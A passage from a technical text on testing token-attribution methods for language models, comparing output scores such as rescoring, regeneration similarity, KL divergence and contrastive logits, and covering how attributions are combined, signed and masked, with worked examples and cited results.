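The response in the previous section's "Paris" example was a single token, so that token's probability could serve as the output score. Models usually write longer responses. A model asked for the capital of France may respond "The capital of France is Paris", and we then need a different output score depending on whether "the output" means the word "Paris", the exact sentence, or the fact it states.

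In "The capital of France is Paris", only the last of the six words is the answer, and after writing the first five, the model can predict it almost without the prompt. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that the probability of the exact sentence can be low even when the model would almost always state the same fact, because tokens with equivalent meanings split the probability.

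### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until someone states the question they are used to answer. Nguyen proposes an Attribution Contract, which lists five things to state, with initials that spell SCOPE. The right-hand column fills them in for the earlier example, where a model translated "The dog is black." into French and the question is which words of the prompt explain the translation.

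| Element | What it specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number that the attribution explains | The log-probability of the French sentence |
| Conditioning | What stays fixed | The French sentence, as the model first wrote it |
| Output | The text to explain | "Le chien est noir." |
| Process | How the model generates text | One token at a time, each depending on those before it |
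| Eligible features | The inputs that can receive attribution | The prompt tokens only |

Nguyen shows what can go wrong when these choices are left unstated. A model includes a false statement in its summary of a document, and a developer runs an attribution method on the false words. Most of the attribution falls on the summary words just before them, so the developer concludes that the document played no part. But the method explained a single next token and allowed earlier summary words to receive attribution, so the result shows only what helped predict that token. Nguyen calls this confusion the self-attribution fallacy. To find the passage that led to the error, the developer would have to hold the summary fixed and score only the document.

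The contract also determines how to test the scores. The test should mask only the eligible features, keep the conditioning unchanged, and measure the score the contract specifies. When the output is a whole response, this means masking prompt tokens and recomputing the probability of the original response, which is called rescoring. Regeneration, in which the model writes a new response, measures something different in Nguyen's framework.

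This rule concerns consistency and does not make rescoring the better measure in general. Rescoring measures how likely the model is to write exactly the original response from the masked prompt, while regeneration measures how closely the text it actually writes from that prompt resembles the original. A developer who wants to know what users would have seen without a given paragraph needs regeneration. Nguyen lets the choice of contract depend on the application.

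In the formulas below, $x'$ is the prompt after some masking step, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ is the original response of $n$ tokens.

### The score of a single token

The simplest output score is the probability of one chosen token of the response, with the tokens before it in place:

$$f(x') = p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

The test can measure the target token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the token's logit. This works well for multiple-choice answers, single-word answers and next-word prediction, where the token is the class. Each masking step takes one run of the network. Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients this way on answers to factual questions. Its ranking did better than random orderings for 91% of the target tokens when the test removed top-ranked inputs, and for 78% when it restored them.

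With longer responses, the result depends heavily on which token the experimenter picks. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for language models, targets the first token of the answer. If the answer begins with "The", measuring that token explains little about why the model went on to name Paris. Picking a later token is also a problem, because the earlier words of the answer may already determine it.

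The choice between logit and probability matters because the two can behave differently. In the earlier example with three city names, the logits were 5, 3 and 0. If masking lowers all of them by 2, they become 3, 1 and −2, but the probabilities stay the same. A curve of logits would show a large drop even though the model's prediction has not changed.

Nguyen measured how much the choice between logit, log-probability and probability affects the attribution itself. OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available language model, generated answers of up to 16 tokens by greedy decoding for 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to each generated token three times, once for each quantity. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens were compared by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and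 by how many of the top five tokens they shared.

| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. A plain gradient would rank the tokens identically for both, since the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which the probability changes, so the two sums weight the points on the path differently. The experiment covers one attribution method and short answers, so the size of the effect for other methods or longer answers is unknown.

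The masking test has a similar problem even when the ranking is already fixed. Suppose a MoRF run masks three tokens in turn. Under ranking A, the probability of the response goes from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.001. Under ranking B, it goes from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.001 and 0.001. A lower average is better in a MoRF run. The average probability, including the starting value, is 0.313 for A and 0.326 for B, so A does slightly better. The average natural logarithm is −2.80 for A and −3.71 for B, so B does much better. Logarithms give a lot of weight to changes among tiny probabilities, such as the fall from 0.05 to 0.001, when the original response is already unlikely. Probabilities mostly reflect the early steps, where the response is still likely. An experimenter should therefore test a ranking on the same score that the attribution explained, and report which score was used.

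### Rescoring the original response

Rescoring extends the single-token score to the whole response. The experimenter appends the original response to the masked prompt and runs the network once. The network computes a distribution over the next token at every position, so this single run supplies the probability of each response token given the ones before it. Their logarithms add up to the log-probability of the response:

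$$\log p(y \mid x') = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as the quantity to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the log-probability of a fixed response to test attribution scores on six models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* also tracks the probability of the original output, but masks the prompt one sentence at a time.

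The probability of a long response is tiny even when the model is confident. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability below one in a billion. Many experimenters therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens and turn the result back into a probability:

$$f(x') = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})\right)$$

This is the length-normalised likelihood, a kind of average probability per token, which is 0.9 in the example. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test attributions for models that take both images and text. Its reciprocal is perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is therefore a discrepancy, and its curve rises when the likelihood curve falls.

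For a single prompt, dividing the log-probability by $n$ only rescales the curves, so it can't change which ranking does better. Over a whole dataset, the division matters because long responses would otherwise dominate the average. Taking the exponential afterwards also changes the shape of the curves, for the same reason that probabilities and logarithms gave different results above.

A fixed response can repeat information that was masked in the prompt. If the experimenter masks "France" in the prompt and scores the response "The capital of France is Paris", "Paris" stays likely because "France" comes before it in the response. But "France" in the response becomes less likely, because no earlier word identifies the country. The sum therefore still reflects the lost information, but only at the point where that information first appears in the response.

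Averaging then spreads that loss over the whole response. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9 under the full prompt, and masking "France" lowers one of them to 0.02. The length-normalised likelihood falls from 0.90 to 0.48 in a response of six tokens, but only to 0.84 in a response of 60, although the log-probability of the whole response drops by the same amount in both cases. So a flat curve for a long response may mean only that most of its words never depended on the masked part of the prompt.

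Rescoring only the final answer is riskier when the model reasons in writing first. Yuan and colleagues describe an image question whose answer depended on an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th among the image's 176 patches when they counted only direct contributions to the answer, but second when they also counted contributions through words the model had generated along the way, such as "wearing" and "badge". If the experimenter masks the cap but leaves those words in place, the final answer will probably remain likely. Yuan and colleagues avoid this in their main tests by scoring the complete response, including the reasoning.

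Rescoring also penalizes paraphrases. If masking a word makes the model prefer "It is Paris" to "The capital of France is Paris", the output score falls even though the answer is the same. The method also requires a model that returns the probabilities of supplied text, which many commercial services do not offer.

### Regenerating the response and comparing texts

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, point out that most high-performing models are available only through closed interfaces. When a service returns text and nothing else, regeneration is the only option. The model writes a new response $y'$ from the masked prompt, and the output score is its similarity to the original:

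$$f(x') = \text{sim}(y', y)$$

Regenerating the response takes much more compute than rescoring because the model has to generate the new response token by token. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token response, the two masking runs need about 2,000 passes for rescoring but about 400,000 generated tokens for regeneration. The similarity measure may also need a second model.

ROUGE-L, a common measure of similarity, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the new text, and recall is its length divided by the length of the original. F1 combines the two:

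$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Word-overlap F1 can score a wrong answer higher than a right one. If the original response is "The capital is Paris", the new response "The capital is Lyon" shares three words with it, so precision and recall are both 3/4 and F1 is 0.75. The correct response "It is Paris" shares only "is Paris", so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57.

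BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts short runs of consecutive words that the two texts share and penalises a new text that is too short. With runs of one and two words, "The capital is Lyon" scores 0.71 and "It is Paris" scores 0.41, so the error is even larger. In a masking test, such errors can give the wrong ranking a better score, because a token that affects only the phrasing may appear more important than one that determines the answer.

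Embedding similarity is less sensitive to wording. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Many paraphrases score high, but so can two sentences on the same topic that state different facts. Changing a name or number, or adding or removing "not", may move the vector very little. For short factual answers, it is often better to check whether the new response contains the right answer.

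Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call any function that turns an output into a number a scalarizer, and compare six of them. One is rescoring by the average log-probability per token. The other five need only text:

- The cosine similarity of sentence embeddings.
- BERTScore, which compares the two texts through the embeddings of their individual tokens.
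- BARTScore, the probability that a second model would write the original response when given the new one.
- A version of BARTScore that uses a summarisation model.
- An entailment score, for which another model judges whether the new response follows from the original.

The entailment score measures whether the new response follows from the original, so a response can become vague and still score well. For example, "The capital is a city" follows from "The capital is Paris". Reversing the direction would catch this case, but it would penalise a new response for leaving out any detail of the original.

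### Where rescoring and regeneration disagree

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JOPA*, report both kinds of score for the same masked prompts. Their method searches for the small set of prompt tokens whose joint removal makes the original response least likely. In their main experiment, they took about 110 prompts from each of three datasets and masked three tokens in every prompt. They compared the old and new responses using BLEU, ROUGE-L and embedding similarity. They also calculated a probability ratio, the length-normalised likelihood of the original response under the masked prompt divided by that under the full prompt.

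Their control condition, in which they masked three random tokens, is the most informative one for choosing an output score. With Meta's LLaMA-2 7B-Chat as the model, it gave these results, where 1 would mean no change:

| Dataset | Probability ratio | ROUGE-L F1 | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.842 | 0.522 | 0.825 |
| tldr_news (news) | 0.944 | 0.741 | 0.923 |
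| MHC (mental-health counselling) | 0.958 | 0.615 | 0.787 |

Of all the responses tested, the counselling responses changed least under masking when measured by the probability ratio, but most when measured by embedding similarity. Chang and colleagues take the ratio of 0.958 as a sign that small random changes to a prompt do not significantly alter the output, but the responses to the masked prompts had a ROUGE-L score of only 0.615 against the original ones.

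Length normalisation explains part of the disagreement. A ratio of 0.958 per token is close to 1, but over a 200-token response it compounds to make the original text about 5,000 times less likely. Wording also drifts when a model regenerates the response. If the model opens with a different word, it continues from that word, and the rest of the text may differ even where the masked tokens had no bearing on it. Rescoring prevents this drift by keeping the response fixed.

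The choice of measure can also change which attribution method ranks higher. On the Alpaca prompts with the same model, Integrated Gradients did better than last-layer attention by the probability ratio (0.726 against 0.770) but worse by embedding similarity (0.725 against 0.672), where lower is better for both. Chang and colleagues' own method came first on every measure they report. Its lead on the probability ratio is unsurprising, because the method searches for tokens that lower that probability when masked. Its lead in ROUGE-L is better evidence, because the search never used that measure. On the counselling prompts, its ROUGE-L score was 0.403, against 0.494 for the next best method.

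### Decoding noise

Random sampling is another source of error in regeneration. If the model samples its tokens, the same unmasked prompt may produce "The capital is Paris" one time and "It is Paris" the next. The ROUGE-L score between these outputs is 0.57, so a score of 0.57 after masking some tokens would be no evidence that those tokens mattered.

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but it also turns gradual changes in probability into sudden changes in the text. Suppose the two most likely opening words have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. A tiny effect of masking can reverse their order and change the whole response. A much larger effect, such as lowering a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.55, might leave the text unchanged because that token is still the most likely. On some systems, even greedy responses vary between runs because the way the hardware groups its calculations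 causes small rounding differences.

The experimenter can account for noise by generating several responses from the full prompt and averaging their discrepancies from the original response. This average is the true starting point of both perturbation curves, and only the discrepancy beyond it can be due to masking. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also includes a step with no tokens masked in its curves. It found its own method about level with *AttnLRP* under both ROUGE-L and perplexity.

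Sampling several responses at every masking step reduces the noise further but takes proportionally more compute. If the score from a single response has a standard deviation of 0.15, averaging nine responses reduces it to 0.05. Repeated samples can also be used to estimate a probability from text alone. If 15 out of 20 responses name Paris, the probability that the model names Paris, in any wording, is about 75%, give or take 10 percentage points. For short factual answers, this may be the best output score available from a text-only service.

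Sampling noise does not favour either the LeRF or the MoRF run on average, but it makes the gap between their curves more uncertain. It also reduces the largest possible gap, because even a perfectly preserved response no longer scores 1. Rescoring avoids this noise because it never samples a new response, but it depends on one particular response, which may have been an unusual draw.

### How much the choice changes the ranking

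Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the attribution rankings that the six scalarizers produce with the same attribution method. They used DistilBART, a small summarisation model, on news articles and Flan-T5-Large, a question-answering model, on short passages. The rankings from the five text-based scalarizers correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.95 for summaries and 0.77 to 0.89 for questions. They correlated with the log-probability ranking at only 0.43 to 0.58 for summaries and 0.44 to 0.47 for questions. The choice between rescoring and regeneration therefore affected the rankings more than the choice of similarity measure.

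Monteiro Paes and colleagues also used each scalarizer to test the rankings from all the others, removing up to 20% of the text in MoRF order. A ranking generally did best when tested with the scalarizer that produced it, as Nguyen's rule suggests. The ranking from log-probability did well under every test, so they recommend log-probability whenever it is available. Where it isn't, they suggest BERTScore because its results come closest to those from log-probability. That advice assumes log-probability is the standard to match, which may not be true for an experimenter studying the meaning of the response.

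The choice of score can also change how large a method's advantage appears. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared their method with a simple alternative, asking the model to rank the parts of its own prompt by importance. With IBM's Granite-3.3-8B and news summaries, the area under the curve of decreases in log-probability was 18.9 for their method and 9.5 for the model's own ranking. With BARTScore, the areas were 15.4 and 12.4, which reduced the method's lead from about 100% to about 24%.

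In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought explanations based on BERTScore better reflected how the model had produced its summary, and 35% chose those based on log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that such a survey measures how people perceive an explanation, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The result therefore does not show that BERTScore is the better test of faithfulness.

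### Comparing the whole distribution

All the scores so far follow one response. Another approach compares the model's predictions over the entire vocabulary before and after masking. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(x') = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x', y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart, so it is a discrepancy. As part of its attribution method, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution* masks one input token at a time and uses this divergence to measure how far the prediction at the start of the answer shifts.

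This measure suits questions about a model's overall predictions, such as which words of an unfinished story affect what could come next. It takes one run of the network per step but requires probabilities for the full vocabulary. It also counts changes that a reader would ignore. For example, if masking shifts probability from "The" to "It" as the opening word, the divergence may be large even though the model would still give the same answer.

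Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *SyntaxShap*, look only at the most likely tokens. They chose the top ten because most of their test sentences had several sensible continuations. Instead of masking tokens step by step, they kept a fixed share of the highest-ranked words and removed the rest. They report the ordinary drop in the probability of the predicted token, along with two new measures. Write $v_1, \dots, v_K$ for the $K$ most likely next tokens under the full prompt, $T_K(x)$ for the set of those tokens, and $T_K(x')$ for the corresponding set under the masked prompt. For a single input, the measures are

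$$\text{div@}K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\, p(v_k \mid x) - p(v_k \mid x') \,\right]$$

$$\text{acc@}K = \frac{\left| T_K(x) \cap T_K(x') \right|}{K}$$

The first measure is the total probability that the original top tokens lose, and the second is the share of them that stay in the top $K$. Neither changes when probability shifts from one likely word to another within the top ten, such as a synonym.

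That tolerance is also the main weakness of top-$K$ measures. Suppose that "Paris" and "Lyon" have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20, and that masking a token swaps them. The model has changed its answer, but the top ten tokens and their total probability are unchanged, so div@10 is 0 and acc@10 is 1. The KL divergence, however, is 0.63, and the probability of "Paris" has fallen by 0.50. Top-$K$ measures make sense where the top tokens are interchangeable, which is seldom true of a factual answer.

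### The contrast with a named alternative

Often the question is why the model wrote one thing rather than another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods tend to point to "from", the word just before the prediction. That word explains why the verb ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose that verb.

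Yin and Neubig therefore compare the predicted token, or target, with an alternative that they call the foil. When they asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", the attribution pointed to "dog". When the foil was "walking", it pointed to "stop". The corresponding output score for a masking test is the difference between the two logits:

$$f(x') = \text{logit}(y_{\text{target}} \mid x') - \text{logit}(y_{\text{foil}} \mid x')$$

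The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because the sum in the softmax formula is the same for both tokens and cancels out. If masking lowers every logit by 2, the difference stays the same, so it avoids the main flaw of a single logit. Evidence that supports both tokens equally also leaves the difference unchanged.

To check whether the contrast helps, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Grammar determines which earlier word should decide between the two, here "teenagers". Across 12 types of sentence pair and two models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions generally ranked the deciding word higher than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. The contrastive versions' advantage tended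 to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one. This tests only whether the scores match what a grammarian would expect. The models could have relied on something else, though that seems less likely for simple agreement than for an open question.

The result depends on the foil, the word the target is compared with. If the foil means the same as the target, the score reflects a choice of wording, and an implausible foil may be easy to rule out for uninteresting reasons. The score can also miss a collapse in both probabilities. If the target falls from 0.70 to 0.0007 and the foil from 0.10 to 0.0001, their ratio is still 7, although nearly all the probability is now on other words. It is therefore sensible to plot the target's probability alongside the score.

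For longer texts, the experimenter can rescore two complete responses and subtract one log-probability from the other. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Lyon" begin with the same three words in the same context, so the log-probabilities of those words cancel. The difference then reflects only the choice of city, without the dilution that affects ordinary rescoring.

### Matching the score to the question

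The choice depends on what the experimenter wants to know and on what the model's interface returns. A service that returns only text limits the experimenter to the third row.

| Question about the prompt | Access needed | Output score | Cost per masking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens made the model choose this one token? | Logits or probabilities at one position | Probability or log-probability of the token | One run of the network |
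| Which tokens made this exact response likely? | Probabilities of a response supplied by the experimenter | Log-probability or length-normalised likelihood | One run |
| Which tokens does the model need to give much the same response? | Text only | Similarity to the original, or the share of sampled responses with the same answer | One or more full responses, plus the comparison |
| Which tokens shape what the model expects next? | Probabilities for the full vocabulary, or for the top $K$ tokens | KL divergence, or top-$K$ overlap | One run |
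| Which tokens made the model prefer this wording or answer to that one? | Logits or log-probabilities of both | Difference between the two | One run for two tokens, two for whole responses |

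## Turning attributions into one ranking of input tokens

A masking test needs a single ranking of the prompt tokens, but most attribution methods explain one response token at a time. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a response of 200, such a method produces 200,000 scores, which must be combined to get that ranking. In *Inseq*, which presents a software library for attributing generated text, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) call combining scores "a fundamental but often overlooked step".

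### Combining the scores of different response tokens

Suppose a prompt mentions that Mumbai is the largest city in India and asks for the capital. The model responds "New Delhi". Treating each word as one token, an attribution method might give three of the prompt tokens these invented scores:

| Prompt token | Score for "New" | Score for "Delhi" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
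| capital | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Mumbai | −2.7 | 0.6 | −2.1 |

"Mumbai" makes "New" less likely because the model becomes more likely to name Mumbai instead. After "New", an Indian city in the prompt makes "Delhi" more likely than "York", so the second score is positive.

Adding up each row gives the order "India", "capital", "Mumbai". The mean gives the same order, since it divides every sum by two. Using only the scores for "New" puts "capital" first, while using only those for "Delhi" puts it last.

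Real scores show the same effect. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which wrongly makes the teacher a man. The word "teacher" has the highest score for "leraar", but its total score over the whole Dutch sentence ranks fourth among the five English words.

Summing each input token's scores over the response tokens suits rescoring, which measures the log-probability of the whole response. That log-probability is the sum of the response tokens' log-probabilities, and for plain gradients or Shapley values, the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions. The summed scores are therefore exactly the attributions for the response's log-probability, provided that they were computed for log-probabilities with the response held fixed. This argument does not apply to attention weights.

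*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* averages instead, but first converts the scores at each step into standard deviations above or below that step's mean. A full stop then carries as much weight as the answer, even if the prompt barely affected the full stop. To test whether the scores locate the answer in a passage, the same paper picks the step with the best result. For 97.68% of its 350 questions, that step came before the model began to write the answer. This selection requires the correct answer, so it can't supply the ranking for a masking test on an open-ended response.

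Some newer methods score the whole response directly. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with every token under study masked, keeping the response fixed. It then uses a backward pass to divide the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens, so that their scores add up to the difference. This takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however long the response is. Explaining each response token separately can be very slow. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for Integrated Gradients at over ten hours for one 5,000-token response.

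### Signed and absolute scores

A negative attribution means that the token lowered the output score, so masking it should raise that score. Sorting by signed attribution places such a token at the bottom of the ranking, while sorting by absolute value can place it near the top.

The table below continues the example, assuming that the contributions are additive. The output score is the log-probability of "New Delhi" minus its value when all three tokens are masked, so it starts at 3.0 + 2.0 − 2.1 = 2.9 and ends at 0.

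| Ranking by | Order | MoRF output scores | LeRF output scores | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | India, capital, Mumbai | 2.9, −0.1, −2.1, 0 | 2.9, 5.0, 3.0, 0 | 2.55 |
| Score for "New" alone | capital, India, Mumbai | 2.9, 0.9, −2.1, 0 | 2.9, 5.0, 2.0, 0 | 2.05 |
| Absolute value of the sum | India, Mumbai, capital | 2.9, −0.1, 2.0, 0 | 2.9, 0.9, 3.0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Sum of the absolute values | Mumbai, India, capital | 2.9, 5.0, 2.0, 0 | 2.9, 0.9, −2.1, 0 | −2.05 |

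The same scores can thus look excellent or worse than chance. The last two rows differ because the two scores for "Mumbai" partly cancel when added with their signs, but not when the experimenter takes their absolute values first.

A signed ranking puts tokens that oppose the response at the bottom and irrelevant tokens somewhere in the middle, so the LeRF curve rises before it falls. An absolute ranking puts irrelevant tokens at the bottom, so the LeRF curve starts flat. Supporting and opposing tokens are mixed at the top, so the MoRF curve may go up and down.

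A signed ranking suits output scores that can rise as well as fall, such as the probability of the response. An absolute ranking suits a discrepancy such as KL divergence, which grows whenever the model's prediction changes. The choice is less obvious when the score is the similarity between the original response and one regenerated after masking. If the original response is "New Delhi", masking "Mumbai" makes that response even more likely, but similarity can't increase once the two texts are identical. Masking opposing tokens therefore changes similarity about as little as masking irrelevant ones, so neither kind should rank at the top.

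Some published descriptions do not match the ranking to the score in this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the standard test as removing the features with the largest attribution magnitude and measuring the drop in the prediction. If a token that opposes the prediction ranks near the top, removing it would raise the prediction and count against a method that had scored the token correctly.

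The sign can also disappear before the experimenter sorts the tokens. A gradient method gives each token one number for every dimension of its embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model, and the experimenter has to combine these numbers into one score. Adding them keeps the sign, but Sarti and colleagues, in a study of gender bias in translation, took the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never negative.

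*MulCPred* (Feng, Carballo and colleagues, 2024) changed the MoRF run to allow for negative scores. Its model predicts what pedestrians will do, and the ranked features are learned visual and movement patterns. The modified run removes all features with negative scores before the first measurement, then removes the positive ones from the highest score down, and finally restores the negative ones. If the scores are faithful, the curve starts at its maximum and only falls. In the "New Delhi" example, it would go 5.0, 2.0, 0, −2.1. Because the run no longer starts from the full input, its area is not comparable with that of an ordinary MoRF run.

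Some test software hides the effect of opposing tokens. In the deletion test that Liang and colleagues use, the output score runs from 1 for the full prompt to 0 for the fully masked one. The software clips values to that range and prevents the curve from rising after a fall. Both "India, capital, Mumbai" and "India, Mumbai, capital" would then produce the MoRF curve 1, 0, 0, 0, although their ABPC values in the table are 2.55 and 0.50.

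### Ties

Setting negative scores to zero makes ties common, because every opposing token then ties with every irrelevant one. Liang and colleagues do this for one of their two deletion measures and rank by signed scores for the other.

Many sorting functions leave tied items in their original order. If 600 of 1,000 prompt tokens score zero, the order of the first 600 steps of the LeRF run then depends on the tokens' positions in the prompt, not on the attribution method. Sorting separately for each run can also put tied tokens in the same left-to-right order both times, so that the LeRF order is no longer the reverse of the MoRF order. Reversing a single list avoids this, but it still treats tied tokens at the beginning of the prompt differently from those at the end, where the question often is.

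A fairer solution is to order tied tokens at random and average the results over several draws. A method that gives every token the same score then has an expected ABPC of zero, as it should. The experimenter can also mask all tied tokens in one step, which takes less compute but leaves fewer points on the curve.

### Which tokens may be masked

Before a chat model receives the user's text, the software adds a start token, template tokens that mark whose turn it is, and often a system prompt with general instructions. The user's text may contain an instruction, a question and a source document.

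Nguyen measured how Integrated Gradients divides attribution among these parts, using the 120 Natural Questions prompts and short OLMoE answers from the comparison of logits and probabilities. The template tokens received 36% of the absolute attribution, the model's own generated tokens 29%, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. Much of the template share fell on the start token, which attracts attention in many models although it carries no content.

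The words the model generated depended on the question, so concluding from these figures that the question mattered less than those words would be the self-attribution fallacy.

Nguyen then repeated the measurement with the generated tokens held fixed and unable to receive attribution. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and the two rankings shared 56% of their top five tokens on average. The order changed because Integrated Gradients follows a different path when the generated tokens keep their real values throughout. Deleting the generated tokens' scores from the original results would not have changed the order of the prompt tokens, so the experimenter has to decide which tokens can receive attribution before computing the scores.

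The problem grows when a model reasons at length before answering. Pan and colleagues applied *AttnLRP* to the final answers of Qwen-3 8B on a task that requires finding several items in a long text. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the share of attribution on generated tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of known key tokens in the top 10% of the prompt ranking fell from 26% to 9%. That ranking already excluded generated tokens, so the order of the prompt tokens had itself become worse.

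The masking test should normally leave the start token and template tokens in place. Masking them mostly measures how the model responds to a malformed prompt, and a method that ranks them high could get a steep MoRF curve for that reason alone. *Attention Consistency* excludes special tokens and instructions and masks only the source passage.

Whether to mask the question or the instruction depends on what the experimenter wants to explain. If the aim is to find the passage behind a claim in a summary, only the document should be eligible for masking. Masking the question too would probably change the response so much that differences between rankings of the document's tokens would hardly show. Leaving the question unmasked also has a drawback, because a model asked for the capital of France may still respond "Paris" from its training when the whole document is masked. Both curves then stay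 flat and ABPC is close to zero for any ranking, which correctly indicates that the response did not need the document.

### Passing influence back through the response

Excluding the generated tokens from the ranking also discards whatever the prompt contributed through them. *Attention Consistency* spreads the attention paid to generated tokens evenly over the prompt. This adds the same amount to every prompt token, so it gives no information about which of them mattered. Leaving this step out changed the method's score for locating answers only from 0.601 to 0.600.

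*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces a more selective method called CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations. It works on top of any attribution method that can score both the prompt and the earlier generated text:

1. Score everything that precedes each generated token or sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated unit add up to 1.
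3. Pass the share that falls on earlier generated text back to whatever that text depended on, until all of it has reached the prompt.

If $A_{t,i}$ is the normalised score of unit $i$ for generated unit $t$, the total influence $c_t(i)$ of a prompt unit $i$ is

$$c_t(i) = A_{t,i} + \sum_{s} A_{t,s}\, c_s(i)$$

where the sum runs over the generated units $s$ before $t$. Suppose a model solves a word problem in two sentences. The first depends on prompt sentence P for 0.9 of its total and on prompt sentence Q for 0.1. The second, which states the answer, depends on P for 0.1, on Q for 0.3 and on the first generated sentence for 0.6. Counting only direct scores for the answer, Q ranks above P. CAGE gives P a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and Q a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so P ranks first.

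The paper compares CAGE with a plain sum of direct scores, which it calls row attribution, using five underlying attribution methods, four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and three datasets. The test masks prompt sentences in MoRF order and measures the area under the curve of the original output's probability, where lower is better. MoreHopQA contains questions that need several facts, and in the Facts task the model must repeat some of the claims in its prompt. These are some of the results for Qwen 3 8B.

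| Underlying method | MoreHopQA, plain sum | MoreHopQA, CAGE | Facts, plain sum | Facts, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.160 |
| Sentence masking | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.159 |

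CAGE had the lower area in every comparison, and always did better on a second measure that penalises scores out of proportion to their effect, though some of these 120 differences were tiny. In another check, the researchers added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured how evenly the attribution covered the relevant ones. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 cases.

The consistency is impressive, but all the tests mask the most relevant tokens first (MoRF). Without a run that masks the least relevant tokens first (LeRF), they provide little evidence about the lower part of the ranking. Setting negative scores to zero does the most harm there, because a sentence that opposes the output can no longer rank below an irrelevant one.

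The paper defends this step by arguing that negative scores flip signs and cancel one another as they pass through the graph. On 100 MoreHopQA prompts with Qwen 3 8B and sentence masking, the area was 0.186 for full CAGE, 0.212 without the normalisation, and 0.214 when negative scores were also kept. The plain sum scored 0.241 to 0.246. The paper concludes that relaxing either rule consistently makes the results worse, but with attention × Integrated Gradients, dropping the normalisation improved the area slightly, from 0.351 to 0.346.

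### Tokens, words and sentences

The experimenter also has to choose how much text to mask at a time. In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a tokenizer may split "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation". A model given one half can often predict the other. Masking whole words avoids this problem.

Masking whole sentences reduces the number of evaluations much further. If a 1,000-token prompt has 50 sentences, the two runs need 100 evaluations instead of 2,000, but the test can't show which word of a sentence mattered. Pan and colleagues criticise CAGE for working at the sentence level and for needing too much computation on long texts. Their method scores individual tokens, but covers the whole stretch of reasoning in a single pass at each step back towards the prompt.

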